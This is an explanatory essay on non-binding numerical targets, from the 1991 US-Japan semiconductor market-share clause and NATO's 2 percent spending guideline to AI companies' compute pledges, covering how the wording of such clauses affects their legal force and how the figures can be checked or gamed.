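# Non-binding numerical targets in AI and compute commitments: whether they can be checked, and their legal status

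## What a non-binding numerical target is

A non-binding numerical target is a figure that governments or companies say they expect or aim for, without taking on a legal duty to reach it. The model case is the semiconductor arrangement of June 1991, in which the United States and Japan named a 20 percent foreign share of the Japanese chip market. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* (Johnson 1996) quotes their agreement that this figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Anyone with the sales data could check whether foreign firms had reached 20 percent, but nobody had promised that they would, so it is not obvious what the consequences of meeting or missing the target should be.

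Non-binding numerical targets appear in trade deals, arms control and, increasingly, promises about AI, where they mostly concern computing power.

### Guarantee, floor, ceiling, disclaimer

A non-binding numerical target is a recorded expectation, not a guarantee, a floor or a ceiling. A guarantee is a promise that the parties will reach the figure, a floor is a minimum, and a ceiling is a maximum. If the figure is 20 percent, a share that stays at 19 percent fails both a guarantee and a floor. A share that reaches 20 percent in one quarter and then falls to 18 percent satisfies the guarantee but breaks the floor.

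Floors and ceilings are easy to mix up. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that the company was committed to giving "at least 20%" of its computing resources to safety work, which is a floor. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024) reproduced his post but also described the share as "up to 20%", which is a ceiling. A company that gave safety work 3% would be within the ceiling but well below the floor.

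A disclaimer removes one or more of these meanings, or removes legal force altogether. The 1991 disclaimer is narrow, covering the market-share figure without affecting the status of the rest of the arrangement. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, gives a sample of the broad kind, under which the whole document "creates no legally binding rights or obligations for its Participants". So a treaty can contain a figure that binds nobody, and a figure can be phrased as a hard minimum even in a text with no legal force.

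An agreement between states that has no legal force is a political commitment. Hollis defines it as one whose commitments are "of an exclusively political or moral nature". If a government breaks it, the others may protest or respond in kind, but they have no legal claim. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the parties to an international agreement must intend it to be legally binding, so a document meant to have only political or moral weight does not qualify. The terminology is still changing. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, uses the term "non-legally binding international agreements". *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents five draft conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted.

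OpenAI's promise fits none of these categories because an agreement in Hollis's sense requires mutual consent, and OpenAI announced its figure by itself. The promise is a non-binding target but not a political commitment, and any legal consequences have to come from domestic law.

### Binding, precise, verified

People who ask whether a target "means anything" may have any of three properties in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

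One is legal force, which determines whether a party that misses the figure has broken the law. The US State Department tells negotiators in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that a non-binding text can still carry significant moral or political weight, which is presumably why governments negotiate over the wording.

A numerical target is checkable if an outsider, using an agreed definition and available data, could tell whether the parties met it. For a percentage target, the result depends heavily on the base, meaning the total of which the target is a share, and on what counts toward the share. The 1986 chip agreement, the predecessor of the 1991 one, contained no formula for market share, so each government used a formula that suited it, as Bartl (1992) recounts in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. Tech Monitor reported that during the talks on its replacement, Japan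 counted the chips that IBM shipped to its own Japanese subsidiary and arrived at a foreign share of 19 percent, while the United States excluded such in-house trade and arrived at 13 percent. The target was therefore almost met by Japan's count but far from met by the American one, without either side falsifying sales. Using a smaller base also changes the result. By Bartl's account, Japan's five major electronics firms were already buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers by mid-1989, if their many subcontractors were excluded.

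Verification is the set of procedures by which one party establishes what another has done, including data exchange, inspection, audit and remote observation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It requires both a right to check and a means of doing so. An inspection clause is of little use if no instrument can detect the activity being inspected, and a company's internal logs may settle a question for the company but not for outsiders who cannot see them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, claimed that the company had not kept its 20 percent commitment, and Altman then reaffirmed the commitment. OpenAI's usage records would probably do much to settle who was right, but a public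 promise does not by itself give anyone outside the company a right to see them.

Legal force and verification vary independently. Nuclear diplomacy supplies an example of every combination:

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | New START (2010), a US–Russian treaty with inspections | The Moscow Treaty (2002), a US–Russian treaty with no verification procedures of its own |
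| Not legally binding | The Iran nuclear deal (2015), political commitments under international inspection | The presidential nuclear initiatives (1991), parallel American and Soviet promises without inspections |

One example per cell proves only that each combination can exist, not that inspection works as well without a treaty. The grid also leaves out precision, since a figure in any of the four cells can be well or poorly defined.

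AI already has something close to the lower left cell. On September 29, 2026, six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page text that President Trump called morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord provides for outside auditors, but they judge whether a company's safety controls work rather than check a number. Some numbers came later, in the form of dates. In December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The words "aim to" weaken the duty but leave the date exact, so a target can be precise even when the commitment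 to meet it is weak.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It can be measured in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, so researchers usually state the size of a training run as a total of operations, often abbreviated FLOP. The speed of a chip is a rate, in operations per second. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A plain count of chips measures what a company has, as a count of trucks does for a haulage firm, while chip-hours and operations measure what it did with them. The quantities are related as follows:

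total operations = number of chips × running time in seconds × top speed per chip × fraction of top speed achieved

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) mentions 10^26 operations as an example of a regulatory threshold. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and manages 40 percent of that in practice, a training run of that size needs about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for about 96 days. At 30 percent, the same 30,000 chips need about 129 days. An outsider therefore can't work out how much training took place from the number of chips without also knowing how long they ran and how efficiently.

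The choice of unit matters for shares too. A company might give its safety team 20 percent of its chips, all of them an older model that runs at a third of the speed of the rest. If every chip runs for the same number of hours, the team has 20 percent of the chips and chip-hours but only about 8 percent of the operations. This allocation is compatible with a pledge of "20 percent of compute", because the pledge doesn't specify a unit.

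Heim and colleagues give four reasons for putting numbers on compute in particular. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity in one place. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a chip from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, and very few firms control the main steps of its supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes much the same case, adding that frontier AI cannot do without compute and that a single company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Other things one might want from an AI developer, such as careful testing or good safety research, have no comparable unit.

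The argument that numerical targets can be checked because they are quantifiable is strongest for hardware, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. It is harder to determine what the chips were doing and for what purpose, and many of the promises are about purpose.

Compute is also an imperfect proxy for what people worry about. Heim and colleagues point out that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. They also note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, needed about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. A system that used little compute can therefore still be capable, at least in a narrow field.

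### Three kinds of AI figure

Numerical commitments about AI come in three main kinds: a share of compute for some purpose, an amount to buy or build, and a limit.

OpenAI's 20 percent target is a share of its compute, so to check it an outsider needs the company's total compute, the amount that went to safety, and a rule for deciding what counts as safety work. The rule is probably the hardest of the three to get. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how a developer divides its compute between training models and running them. That would be of limited help, because safety researchers both train and run models. An experiment that makes a model more obedient could count as safety research or as product development, and the hardware would perform the same operations either way.

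A target for how much to buy or build can be a number of chips, a data center's electrical capacity or a sum of money. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-center project in January 2025, they said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. Such targets are often the easiest to check, because purchases leave invoices and data centers are large buildings that are hard to hide. A spending target doesn't fix the amount of compute, however, because chip prices change. A company could spend the full sum and still buy fewer chips than people expected.

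A limit is a ceiling on what developers may do, unlike a threshold that only triggers a duty. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting scheme in which a developer would have to notify a government or an international body before a very large training run but could then go ahead, whereas a limit would prohibit any run that exceeded it. It is hard to show that a developer kept to a limit, because that means ruling out a larger run somewhere else, and developers can rent data-center capacity in other countries.

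Fixed limits and fixed amounts also become outdated as AI systems use more compute, whereas a 20 percent share of a company's compute grows with the company's total. As of 2024, Heim and colleagues put the doubling time of the compute used to train notable AI systems at six months. At that pace, a typical notable training run grows sixteenfold in two years, and a limit that once affected only the very largest projects starts to restrict ordinary ones. They therefore recommend reviewing any such threshold regularly.

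Limits can also be set in units other than compute. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the initial limit should be, so the proposal does not yet have a number. Anthropic, a rival developer, set a limit in days. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it announced on November 30 that after training a model that advances the frontier of AI, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. The number is exact, but the wait starts only when a model "advances the frontier", so an outsider would need a definition of that phrase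 before counting the days.

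## How the clauses are worded

The wording of the Japanese chip target survives in two versions. The first is in *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), a confidential letter that accompanied the first chip agreement. The second is the public text of 1991, which added the disclaimer.

### The 1986 side letter

In the letter, the Japanese government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign chip sales in Japan will grow. Neither government adopts that expectation. Japan acknowledges only that American chip makers hold it, which was true when Japan gave the acknowledgment, and no later sales figure could make it false.

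Two further verbs commit Japan to slightly more, though neither is a promise to reach the share. Japan "considers that this can be realized", an opinion about feasibility that would make it awkward to argue later that the share was never achievable. It also "welcomes its realization", which would make it embarrassing for the government to obstruct foreign sales afterwards.

The figure is "at least slightly above 20 percent". The wording is odd because "at least" sets a minimum, but "slightly above" has no exact value. On a literal reading, a share of exactly 20 percent falls short, but it is unclear by how much.

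The share consists of sales by "foreign capital-affiliated companies", so it depends on who owns the seller. Chips made in Japan by an American-owned factory would presumably count, as would chips from European or Korean companies. Bartl explains that the governments wrote "foreign" instead of "American" to avoid trouble with the most-favored-nation rule, which requires a country to give all its trading partners any advantage it gives one of them. The share is measured against "the Japanese market", but the clause gives no formula. The deadline is "in five years", which leaves open whether the share has to pass 20 percent for a year, a quarter or a month.

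The letter then makes reaching the figure depend on competitive factors, the sales efforts of the foreign companies, the purchasing efforts of Japanese users and the efforts of both governments. This list is so wide that either side can blame the other for a miss. When American chip makers complained in 1989 that the market was still closed, Japanese chip makers replied, by Bartl's account, that the Americans would have to start making chips for consumer electronics, which accounted for 41 percent of Japanese demand. The letter contains no method for deciding between such explanations.

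The verb changes to "will" only in the next paragraph, which says Japan "will encourage Japanese users to purchase more foreign-based semiconductors" and mentions a new organization to help foreign companies sell. This is the closest the letter comes to an obligation, and it concerns conduct rather than a number. An outsider could check whether the organization existed, but would find it much harder to judge whether Japan had encouraged anyone enough.

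The public agreement of the same year had no market-share figure. Its text is in *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), a document of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system that preceded the World Trade Organization. The two governments described their exchange of notes as "constituting an agreement" that would enter into force, which is wording used in binding texts. They agreed to meet at least three times a year at first, and at least twice a year later, to "measure and evaluate progress". If the arrangement was not achieving its objectives, they had to hold emergency consultations, and if those failed, either side could end it with 60 days' notice.

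The governments put the number and the schedule for measuring progress in separate documents. They still intended the industry to see the number. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact With Japan* reported that the private document containing it would circulate among chip makers on both sides of the Pacific.

The United States later maintained that Japan had guaranteed the 20 percent. Japan insisted that it had only agreed to support an American goal, and its reading fit the wording better.

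### What changed in 1991

In the talks on a new agreement, American negotiators asked Japan to pledge a 20 percent share by the end of 1992. Japan declined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Agrees to U.S. Trade Plan*. Bartl writes that the two sides settled when Japan accepted the figure in the public text and the United States, in return, dropped the remaining $165 million of the trade sanctions it had imposed in 1987 over access to the chip market.

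The agreed sentence, as Johnson quotes it, keeps the first two verbs and still attributes the expectation to the American industry. Japan recognizes that the industry "expects that the foreign market share will grow to more than 20 percent" by the end of 1992, and considers that this can be realized. "More than" replaced "at least slightly above", which made the threshold exact, and a calendar date replaced the five-year period.

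People were already misquoting the clause two months after the signing, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Review of Ongoing Trade Negotiations and Completed Trade Agreements* (1992). Joseph Massey, the American trade official responsible for Japan, called the 20 percent "our expectation", although the text attributes it to the industry. Alan Wolff, counsel for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' lobby, testified that both governments had agreed the share "should reach at least 20 percent". His version attributed the figure to the governments, used a stronger verb and restored the minimum. The chairman, Senator Max Baucus, spoke of an American share instead of a foreign one and gave the deadline as July 1992, which is earlier than in the text.

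The disclaimer (no guarantee, no ceiling, no floor) was there to block readings like Wolff's, and each of its three denials protects somebody different.

Denying a guarantee mainly protected the Japanese government. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) points out that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could urge firms to buy foreign chips but had no direct way to make them. The government would therefore have been guaranteeing purchases it did not control. The denial probably suited some American officials too. Carla Hills, the US Trade Representative, had criticized the 20 percent figure as "managed trade", meaning that governments rather than customers decide who sells how much.

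The statement that 20 percent was not a ceiling benefited foreign chip makers. If Japanese officials treated 20 percent as all that foreigners were owed, they could discourage purchases beyond it, as a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1996) warned. The American industry had reason to want more than 20 percent. In a 1990 report that the Senate Finance Committee reprinted, the SIA estimated that foreign firms would have held 24 to 40 percent of the Japanese market in 1986 if it had been open.

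Denying a floor protects the Japanese government and the Japanese companies that buy chips. If 20 percent were a floor, a fall from 21 percent in one quarter to 19 percent in the next would look like backsliding that MITI had to correct, and a company that switched to a cheaper Japanese supplier could be pressed to switch back. Denying only a guarantee would not have contradicted the SIA's position, because the same 1990 report insisted that the earlier 20 percent figure was "not a guaranteed share" and also called it a minimum.

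The governments disclaimed the figure but also made it much easier to check. Under the 1986 agreement they had worked from estimates. Bartl explains that under the new one, foreign chip makers would report their Japanese sales to the US government, which would calculate total foreign sales, while MITI would calculate the size of the whole market. The two governments would then verify the sales data together. Japan's own figure for the foreign share fell from 19 to 16 percent immediately after the arrangement took effect. Such a sudden drop presumably came from the new definitions, not from lost sales.

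The governments could still disagree about whether the share had reached 20 percent, because they had agreed on two formulas instead of one. Only the Japanese formula counted chips that American firms made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese firms made under an American brand. Baucus complained at the hearing that if the Japanese formula applied, the benchmark was little more than symbolic. A footnote in the published text, *Japan-United States* (1992), requires products to be valued consistently in the numerator and denominator but postpones deciding how to adjust the values.

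A single document made the figure both more explicitly non-binding and easier to check, which is good evidence that a target can become less binding while becoming more checkable.

### The transatlantic figures of 2025

In August 2025 the European Union and the United States issued a joint statement on trade. Under it, the EU "intends to" buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also "intends to" buy American oil, gas and nuclear products with an expected value of $750 billion through 2028. European companies "are expected to" invest an additional $600 billion in the United States over the same period.

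"Intends to" is closer to a promise than anything Japan signed, because the EU is describing its own plans instead of acknowledging someone else's hopes. "Are expected to" is weaker and vaguer. The 1986 letter at least identified who held the expectation, but the investment sentence does not, and the companies that would have to spend the money were not parties to the statement. None of the three figures comes with a disclaimer like the one from 1991, so it is the verbs that make them less than firm commitments.

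The chip and energy figures appear in the same document with the same verb, but only the energy figure has an end date. In an analysis for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Pablo Chavez notes that the energy provision runs through 2028, while the chip provision has no timeline and doesn't specify who will buy or how many chips. After 2028, anyone with the trade data can compare energy purchases with $750 billion. The EU could meet the chip figure, but no one could establish that it had missed it, because however little it has bought by a given day, it may still intend to buy the rest.

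It is also unclear what counts toward the $40 billion. Chavez could find only about $26 billion in European public programs for AI computing, much of it for buildings and operations. One way to close the gap would be to count chips that member states buy outside the EU's joint supercomputing program, but the chip pledge does not specify whether they count. In return for the pledge, the United States commits only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once Europe has adopted matching security rules.

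### The parts of a clause

Besides the figure, base, date and disclaimer, clauses like these can have four other parts. The holder is whoever has the expectation or intention, and the verb connects a party to it. The conditions are what reaching the figure depends on, and the review is any procedure for revisiting it.

| Part | 1986 side letter | 1991 text | 2025 chip figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | US chip industry | US chip industry | The EU |
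| Verb | Japan recognizes, considers realizable, welcomes | Japan recognizes, considers realizable | Intends to purchase |
| Figure | At least slightly above 20 percent | More than 20 percent | At least $40 billion |
| Base | Japanese market, no formula | Japanese market, two formulas | None needed for a sum of money, but no rule on whose purchases count |
| Date | In five years | End of 1992 | None |
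| Conditions | Competition and the efforts of sellers, buyers and governments | Efforts of sellers and buyers, by Massey's account | None on the purchase itself |
| Disclaimer | None | Not a guarantee, ceiling or floor | None |
| Review | None in the letter | Regular consultations, with new goals possible after three years | None for this figure |

Broadly, a target's legal force depends on the verb and the disclaimer, while whether it can be checked depends on the figure, the base, the date and the available data. If that is right, a drafter should be able to change a target's legal force without affecting whether it can be checked, and vice versa.

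### Softening one sentence

A binding AI commitment might read, "The company shall devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research in 2027," in a contract that the other party is entitled to enforce. An annex could define compute as chip-hours on every chip the company owns or rents, list the projects that count as safety research, and give an outside auditor access to the usage logs. If the company ran 1 billion chip-hours in 2027 and spent 230 million of them on safety research, the auditor would report 23 percent and the company would be in breach.

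If the clause instead says the company "shall use reasonable efforts to devote" 25 percent, the company still has a duty, but only to try. The other party has to show that the company could reasonably have done more. The auditor's 23 percent figure is just as reliable, but it is no longer enough to decide whether the company kept its promise, because effort is harder to measure than chip-hours.

If the clause says the company "intends to devote" 25 percent, the company has no duty to reach that figure. The clause only states its plans on the day it signed. That statement could be dishonest if the company had no such plans, but a later shortfall does not make it false. The auditor can still measure the share and report that it was 23 percent.

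The 1986 wording goes further: "The company recognizes its safety researchers' expectation that they will receive 25 percent, and considers that this can be realized." Here the company doesn't even state a plan of its own. A disclaimer would have little legal force left to remove, but it would rule out some arguments, such as that the company accepted the expectation by "recognizing" it. Whether a court or tribunal would treat such words as decisive is a separate legal question. Under all these versions, the auditor still finds 23 percent, 2 percentage points below the target.

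Other wording can weaken a commitment even if it says "shall". Suppose a company commits 25 percent of its compute to safety research in 2027 but uses only 230 million of its billion chip-hours for it, or 23 percent. If the clause says "about 25 percent", a judge has to decide whether 23 is close enough. If it says "25 percent of its research compute" and research takes 600 million chip-hours, the same 230 million is 38 percent, so the company meets the target without giving safety research any more compute. Without an annex defining which compute counts, both 23 and 38 percent are defensible answers. Without "in 2027", the company can reply that it has not finished yet. If the auditor loses access to the logs, the company may be in breach without anyone outside knowing.

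Whether a target can be checked and whether it is legally binding are not fully separate questions. A drafter can weaken the verb until it no longer binds the company without changing the figure, but a vague enough figure also weakens the duty, because a court that cannot tell what the company promised may decline to enforce it. Conditions affect both checking and enforcement. If the company owes 25 percent "provided that chip supplies allow", a shortage excuses a miss, and the auditor has to investigate the chip market as well as the logs.

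The drafter can also use a non-binding verb for the target and a binding one for the reporting: "The company aims to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research in 2027, and shall report the share it reached to the auditor by March 31, 2028." Under this version, the company breaks a promise if it withholds the number, but not if it reaches only 23 percent.

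## Three views of what such a target achieves

A clause that requires a company to report a share, but not to reach a target, is worth negotiating only if people act on numbers that don't bind them. Researchers and negotiators disagree about whether people do. Some think regular review produces results and legal force adds little, or even does harm. Others think a stronger party will enforce any figure it can check, however soft the wording. A third group thinks a figure nobody has to reach is mostly publicity.

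### Review without legal force

An influential 1991 article by the political scientist Charles Lipson, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), explains why states choose informal agreements. No court can reliably order a state to pay compensation for breaking an agreement, as a domestic court can when someone breaks a contract. States therefore have to enforce their own agreements, and Lipson calls the term "binding agreement" a "misleading hyperbole". On his account, a treaty works mainly by putting the signatories' reputations at stake, because a government that breaks a solemn public promise will find it harder to reach later agreements.

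Informal agreements put less reputation at stake, but governments can conclude them quickly, without ratification, and revise them when circumstances change. In one of Lipson's examples, a numerical one, the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, set their production quotas informally so that they can adjust them as the oil market moves, even though the quotas are central to their economies. This flexibility also makes informal agreements easier to abandon, which is why Lipson expects most arms control to take treaty form. The article therefore supports the claim that states comply for reasons other than legal force, but not the claim that formality is useless.

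The bolder claim, that binding commitments can do harm, comes from research on the environment. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collected studies of how governments carried out such commitments and whether this changed behavior. *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (Victor, 2016) revisits the findings. In Europe's acid rain agreements, governments hesitated to bind themselves to cuts they weren't sure they could make, but offered ambitious "stretch" goals when the commitment was non-binding. Countries around the North Sea combined such goals with regular high-level conferences and a review of what each government had done. Governments often fell short and had to explain why, and over time the goals turned into practical plans.

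Suppose a government is confident that it can cut a pollutant by 30 percent and thinks 50 percent might be possible. If its neighbors demand a binding promise, it offers 30 percent and delivers it. If they ask only for a non-binding target, it names 50 percent and reaches 40. It misses that target but cuts the pollutant by 10 percentage points more than it would have under the binding promise. This only works if the higher target makes the government try harder, which the review is meant to ensure.

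Supporters of review also argue that a government that misses a target very often hasn't decided to cheat. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes make this argument about treaties in a 1993 article in Simmons and Steinberg's collection. If they are right, asking for an explanation may achieve more than threatening a penalty.

Victor endorses non-binding agreements only "under special circumstances", chiefly when governments are very unsure what they can deliver at home. Victor argues that costlier cooperation requires ways to check whether each country is doing its part, and eventually enforcement. An earlier article, *Enforcing International Law* (Victor 2000), warned that the evidence for weak enforcement was misleading and did not apply to global warming.

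### NATO's 2 percent guideline

The military alliance NATO provides the best case for review. Its defense ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defense. At the Wales summit in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, heads of government "agreed to aim to spend" that share by 2024, in the words of CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* The guideline is a political commitment, so a member that spent less broke no law.

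The figure is unusually easy to check. NATO (2026) publishes a detailed definition of defense spending that includes military pensions but excludes civil defense. Spending on police and coast guards counts only for the share of those forces that has military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad. Each defense ministry reports its spending under this definition (NATO, 2025), and the alliance publishes an annual table of every member's share.

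Only three members met the guideline in 2014, according to Defence Matters. In its annual report in March 2026, NATO said that every member had met it in 2025, but in July it published revised figures based on actual spending instead of plans. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) counts 28 members above 2 percent and three below it: Czechia at 1.86 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 percent and Albania at 1.48 percent. (Iceland, the remaining member, has no armed forces.) NATO expects only Slovenia to fall short in 2026. European members and Canada spent $571 billion in total. The three countries' combined shortfall was $800 million, which Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, dismissed as marginal, according to Topky.sk's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky*.

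The threat from Russia, rather than the non-binding guideline, may explain most of the rise from three to 28 in the number of NATO members spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. Only three members spent that much in 2014, when the guideline was eight years old and the common definition of defence spending was about fifty. The Adam Smith Institute's *NATO Member Defence Spending* finds that members have increased their shares particularly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) reports that the countries closest to Russia raised their spending most. The top four in NATO's estimates for 2026 are Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, all between 4.6 and 5.4 percent. The guideline was the same for every member, so it can't explain these differences between them.

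Fear of Russia doesn't explain everything either. By ICDS's count, 12 of the 28 members above 2 percent in 2025 were only just above it. If governments had set their budgets by the threat alone, the less exposed countries would probably be scattered on both sides of 2 percent. The bunching just above it suggests that governments were budgeting to reach it. The most plausible reading is that fear of Russia made governments willing to spend more, and that the guideline influenced how much more the less exposed ones spent. The figures can't show whether those governments were responding to the yearly review or to pressure from the United States.

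### Enforcement by the stronger party

According to Metro's *NAVO* (2026), the United States and other members pressed those behind on defense spending before the Ankara summit of July 2026, and Albania learned that it might lose the right to host the next summit. Albania and Czechia raised their spending. The United States' own share had meanwhile fallen from 3.71 percent of GDP in 2014 to about 3.2 percent, still well above the guideline.

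The wording also became firmer. At the 2023 Vilnius summit, the 2014 aim became "an enduring commitment" to spend at least 2 percent. Metro now refers to the figure as an agreed lower limit and to the "obligations" of countries that fall short. In 2025 the leaders set a new target of 5 percent by 2035, and Spain negotiated an exemption, as CSIS notes. This suggests that Spain's government saw the target as more than a hope.

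Japanese trade negotiators in the 1990s and economists who opposed managed trade, including Jagdish Bhagwati, argued that a target outsiders can check becomes an obligation in practice, because a stronger party can compare the result with the number and punish a weaker party for missing the target. In their view, the weaker party can quote a disclaimer but isn't protected by it. By then the United States was already treating the chip market-share target as a Japanese guarantee.

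When the Clinton administration demanded purchasing targets for American cars and car parts, Japan refused to accept any. *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?* (Latham 1996), a paper for the free-market Cato Institute, describes how the dispute ended. The two sides settled in June 1995, hours before the United States was to impose a 100 percent tariff on 13 Japanese luxury models. Mickey Kantor, the US Trade Representative, called the agreement "quantifiable". The Japanese negotiators replied that they had given no government guarantees, and in private they were delighted to have kept market-share figures out of the agreement.

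Their refusal makes sense if a non-binding target is dangerous. If Japan had accepted a market share as a hope and American sales had then fallen short, Washington could have presented the gap as proof that the Japanese market was closed. Latham complains that American officials already treated small market shares as such proof, although Ford had not introduced a right-hand-drive car for Japan until 1993. The economists objected to managed trade more broadly, arguing that it leads to bureaucratic manipulation of trade instead of open markets.

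Research on informal agreements gives this view some support. Koremenos (2014) quotes an argument by Cogan that such agreements take account of differences in power that states cannot acknowledge formally. A related study, *What's left out and why?*, predicts which international agreements should contain enforcement provisions and then identifies those that don't. The idea is that states may have left punishment informal in these cases. If so, a missing penalty clause is poor evidence that a shortfall will go unpunished.

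The car dispute also shows a weakness in the argument. The United States threatened Japan with tariffs although Japan had never agreed to a figure for cars, so a strong party can punish a weaker one without a target. The number may only make the complaint easier to justify. Stronger parties also don't always punish a missed target. Slovenia missed 2 percent in 2025 and will probably miss it again in 2026, yet Metro reports that Rutte is not worried, because a new government there is expected to spend more.

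It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a checkable figure works like an obligation when another party wants it met and has leverage it is prepared to use. NATO's smaller members face such a party, but an AI company that announces a figure on its own may not, unless a regulator, an investor or a large customer takes an interest.

### Publicity

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the skeptical view its scholarly basis in a 1996 article, also in Simmons and Steinberg's collection. They accepted that states generally comply with regulatory treaties, and with little enforcement, but denied that this was good news, because the treaties states write often require little more than they would have done anyway. They found that self-interest and enforcement matter a good deal when states fail to comply.

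This argument was made about treaties, but it applies at least as well to targets. If a country already plans to spend 2.1 percent of GDP on defense, it can promise "at least 2 percent" without changing its plans. Meeting the target is then little evidence that the target had any effect, and missing it has no legal consequences, so the target mainly produces an announcement. Victor, who is otherwise hopeful about flexible climate agreements, says much the same about the Paris deal's $100 billion a year in climate finance, which in his view did little beyond what was already happening.

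The argument applies easily to AI companies. A company that pledges a share of its compute to safety research gets credit when it announces the pledge. Any shortfall becomes public later, and perhaps only if an insider complains, as Jan Leike did about OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

Skeptics also worry that non-binding targets displace binding rules. A legislature considering a legal minimum can point to a voluntary pledge and wait. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2022) finds that non-binding agreements between states have become more common and increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Lipson suggests that informal agreements may have fewer defenders because they skip the debate over ratification, which brings together officials and private groups who care about an agreement and later help keep it alive.

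It is hard to prove, however, that non-binding targets displace treaties, because the growth of non-binding agreements doesn't show whether governments would otherwise have signed treaties or signed nothing. NATO's guideline instead grew stronger, from a ministers' guideline to a commitment by heads of government to a minimum, although it never became law. The claim that such targets are empty is easier to test, but the test requires an estimate of what the parties would have done without the target, as well as a record of which targets were met.

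### Gaming the measure

Any figure that matters also gives people a reason to change the measurement instead of their conduct, a problem often called Goodhart's law. The Czech government, for example, put its defense spending for 2026 at about 185 billion crowns, or 2.07 percent of GDP, according to Lidovky.cz's *Výdaje na obranu budou prioritou, vzkázal šéf NATO. Česku hrozí propad*. About 30 billion of that came from outside the defense ministry's budget, mostly for transport infrastructure, which experts expected NATO to reject. Without that money, the share was about 1.73 percent. Counting roads isn't fraud, since armies use them, but a government that needs another 0.3 percent of GDP has a strong incentive to count them as defense spending.

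The stronger party can do the same. American car makers put their share of the Japanese market in 1995 at 1.4 percent. Latham points out that they counted buses, trucks, minicars and small passenger cars as part of that market, though they made none of these for Japan. Without those vehicles, their American-built cars had 5 percent of the market.

The $6 billion value of the threatened sanctions rested on a similar choice. A committee of American industry officials estimated how many replacement parts Japanese barriers had kept American firms from selling. It assumed that American parts should have the same share of the market in Japan as they had on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That average was 20.41 percent, but it included 77.53 percent in Canada and 25.69 percent in Mexico, where American car makers had their own factories. The share was 3.57 percent in Germany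 and 1.8 percent in France.

Defenders of numerical targets can reply that legal force doesn't solve the problem. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, measured against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* explains that Russia had therefore already made huge reductions without any climate policy. Making a target binding may even give the parties more reason to game it, since they have more to lose by missing it.

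A better remedy is a detailed definition applied by someone other than the reporting party. In March 2026, NATO put Czech defense spending for 2025 at 2.01 percent of GDP, and a former defense minister welcomed this as an answer to those who had accused the Czechs of cheating. Four months later, the revised figure was 1.86 percent. NATO also asks members to spend at least 20 percent of their defense budgets on major equipment and related research. A country that reached 2 percent by raising military pensions would do badly on that measure.

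The remedy depends on how well the target defines what counts toward it. NATO's new target includes up to 1.5 percent of GDP for "broader" security spending, which covers infrastructure, innovation and civil preparedness. ICDS notes that the official figures leave out progress on this part. A company's figure for safety compute is probably closer to this loose category than to core defense spending.

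### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- **Does the disclaimer settle the law?** The case for review assumes that it does. Governments and companies will name ambitious figures only if they trust that no court will later turn an aim into a duty.
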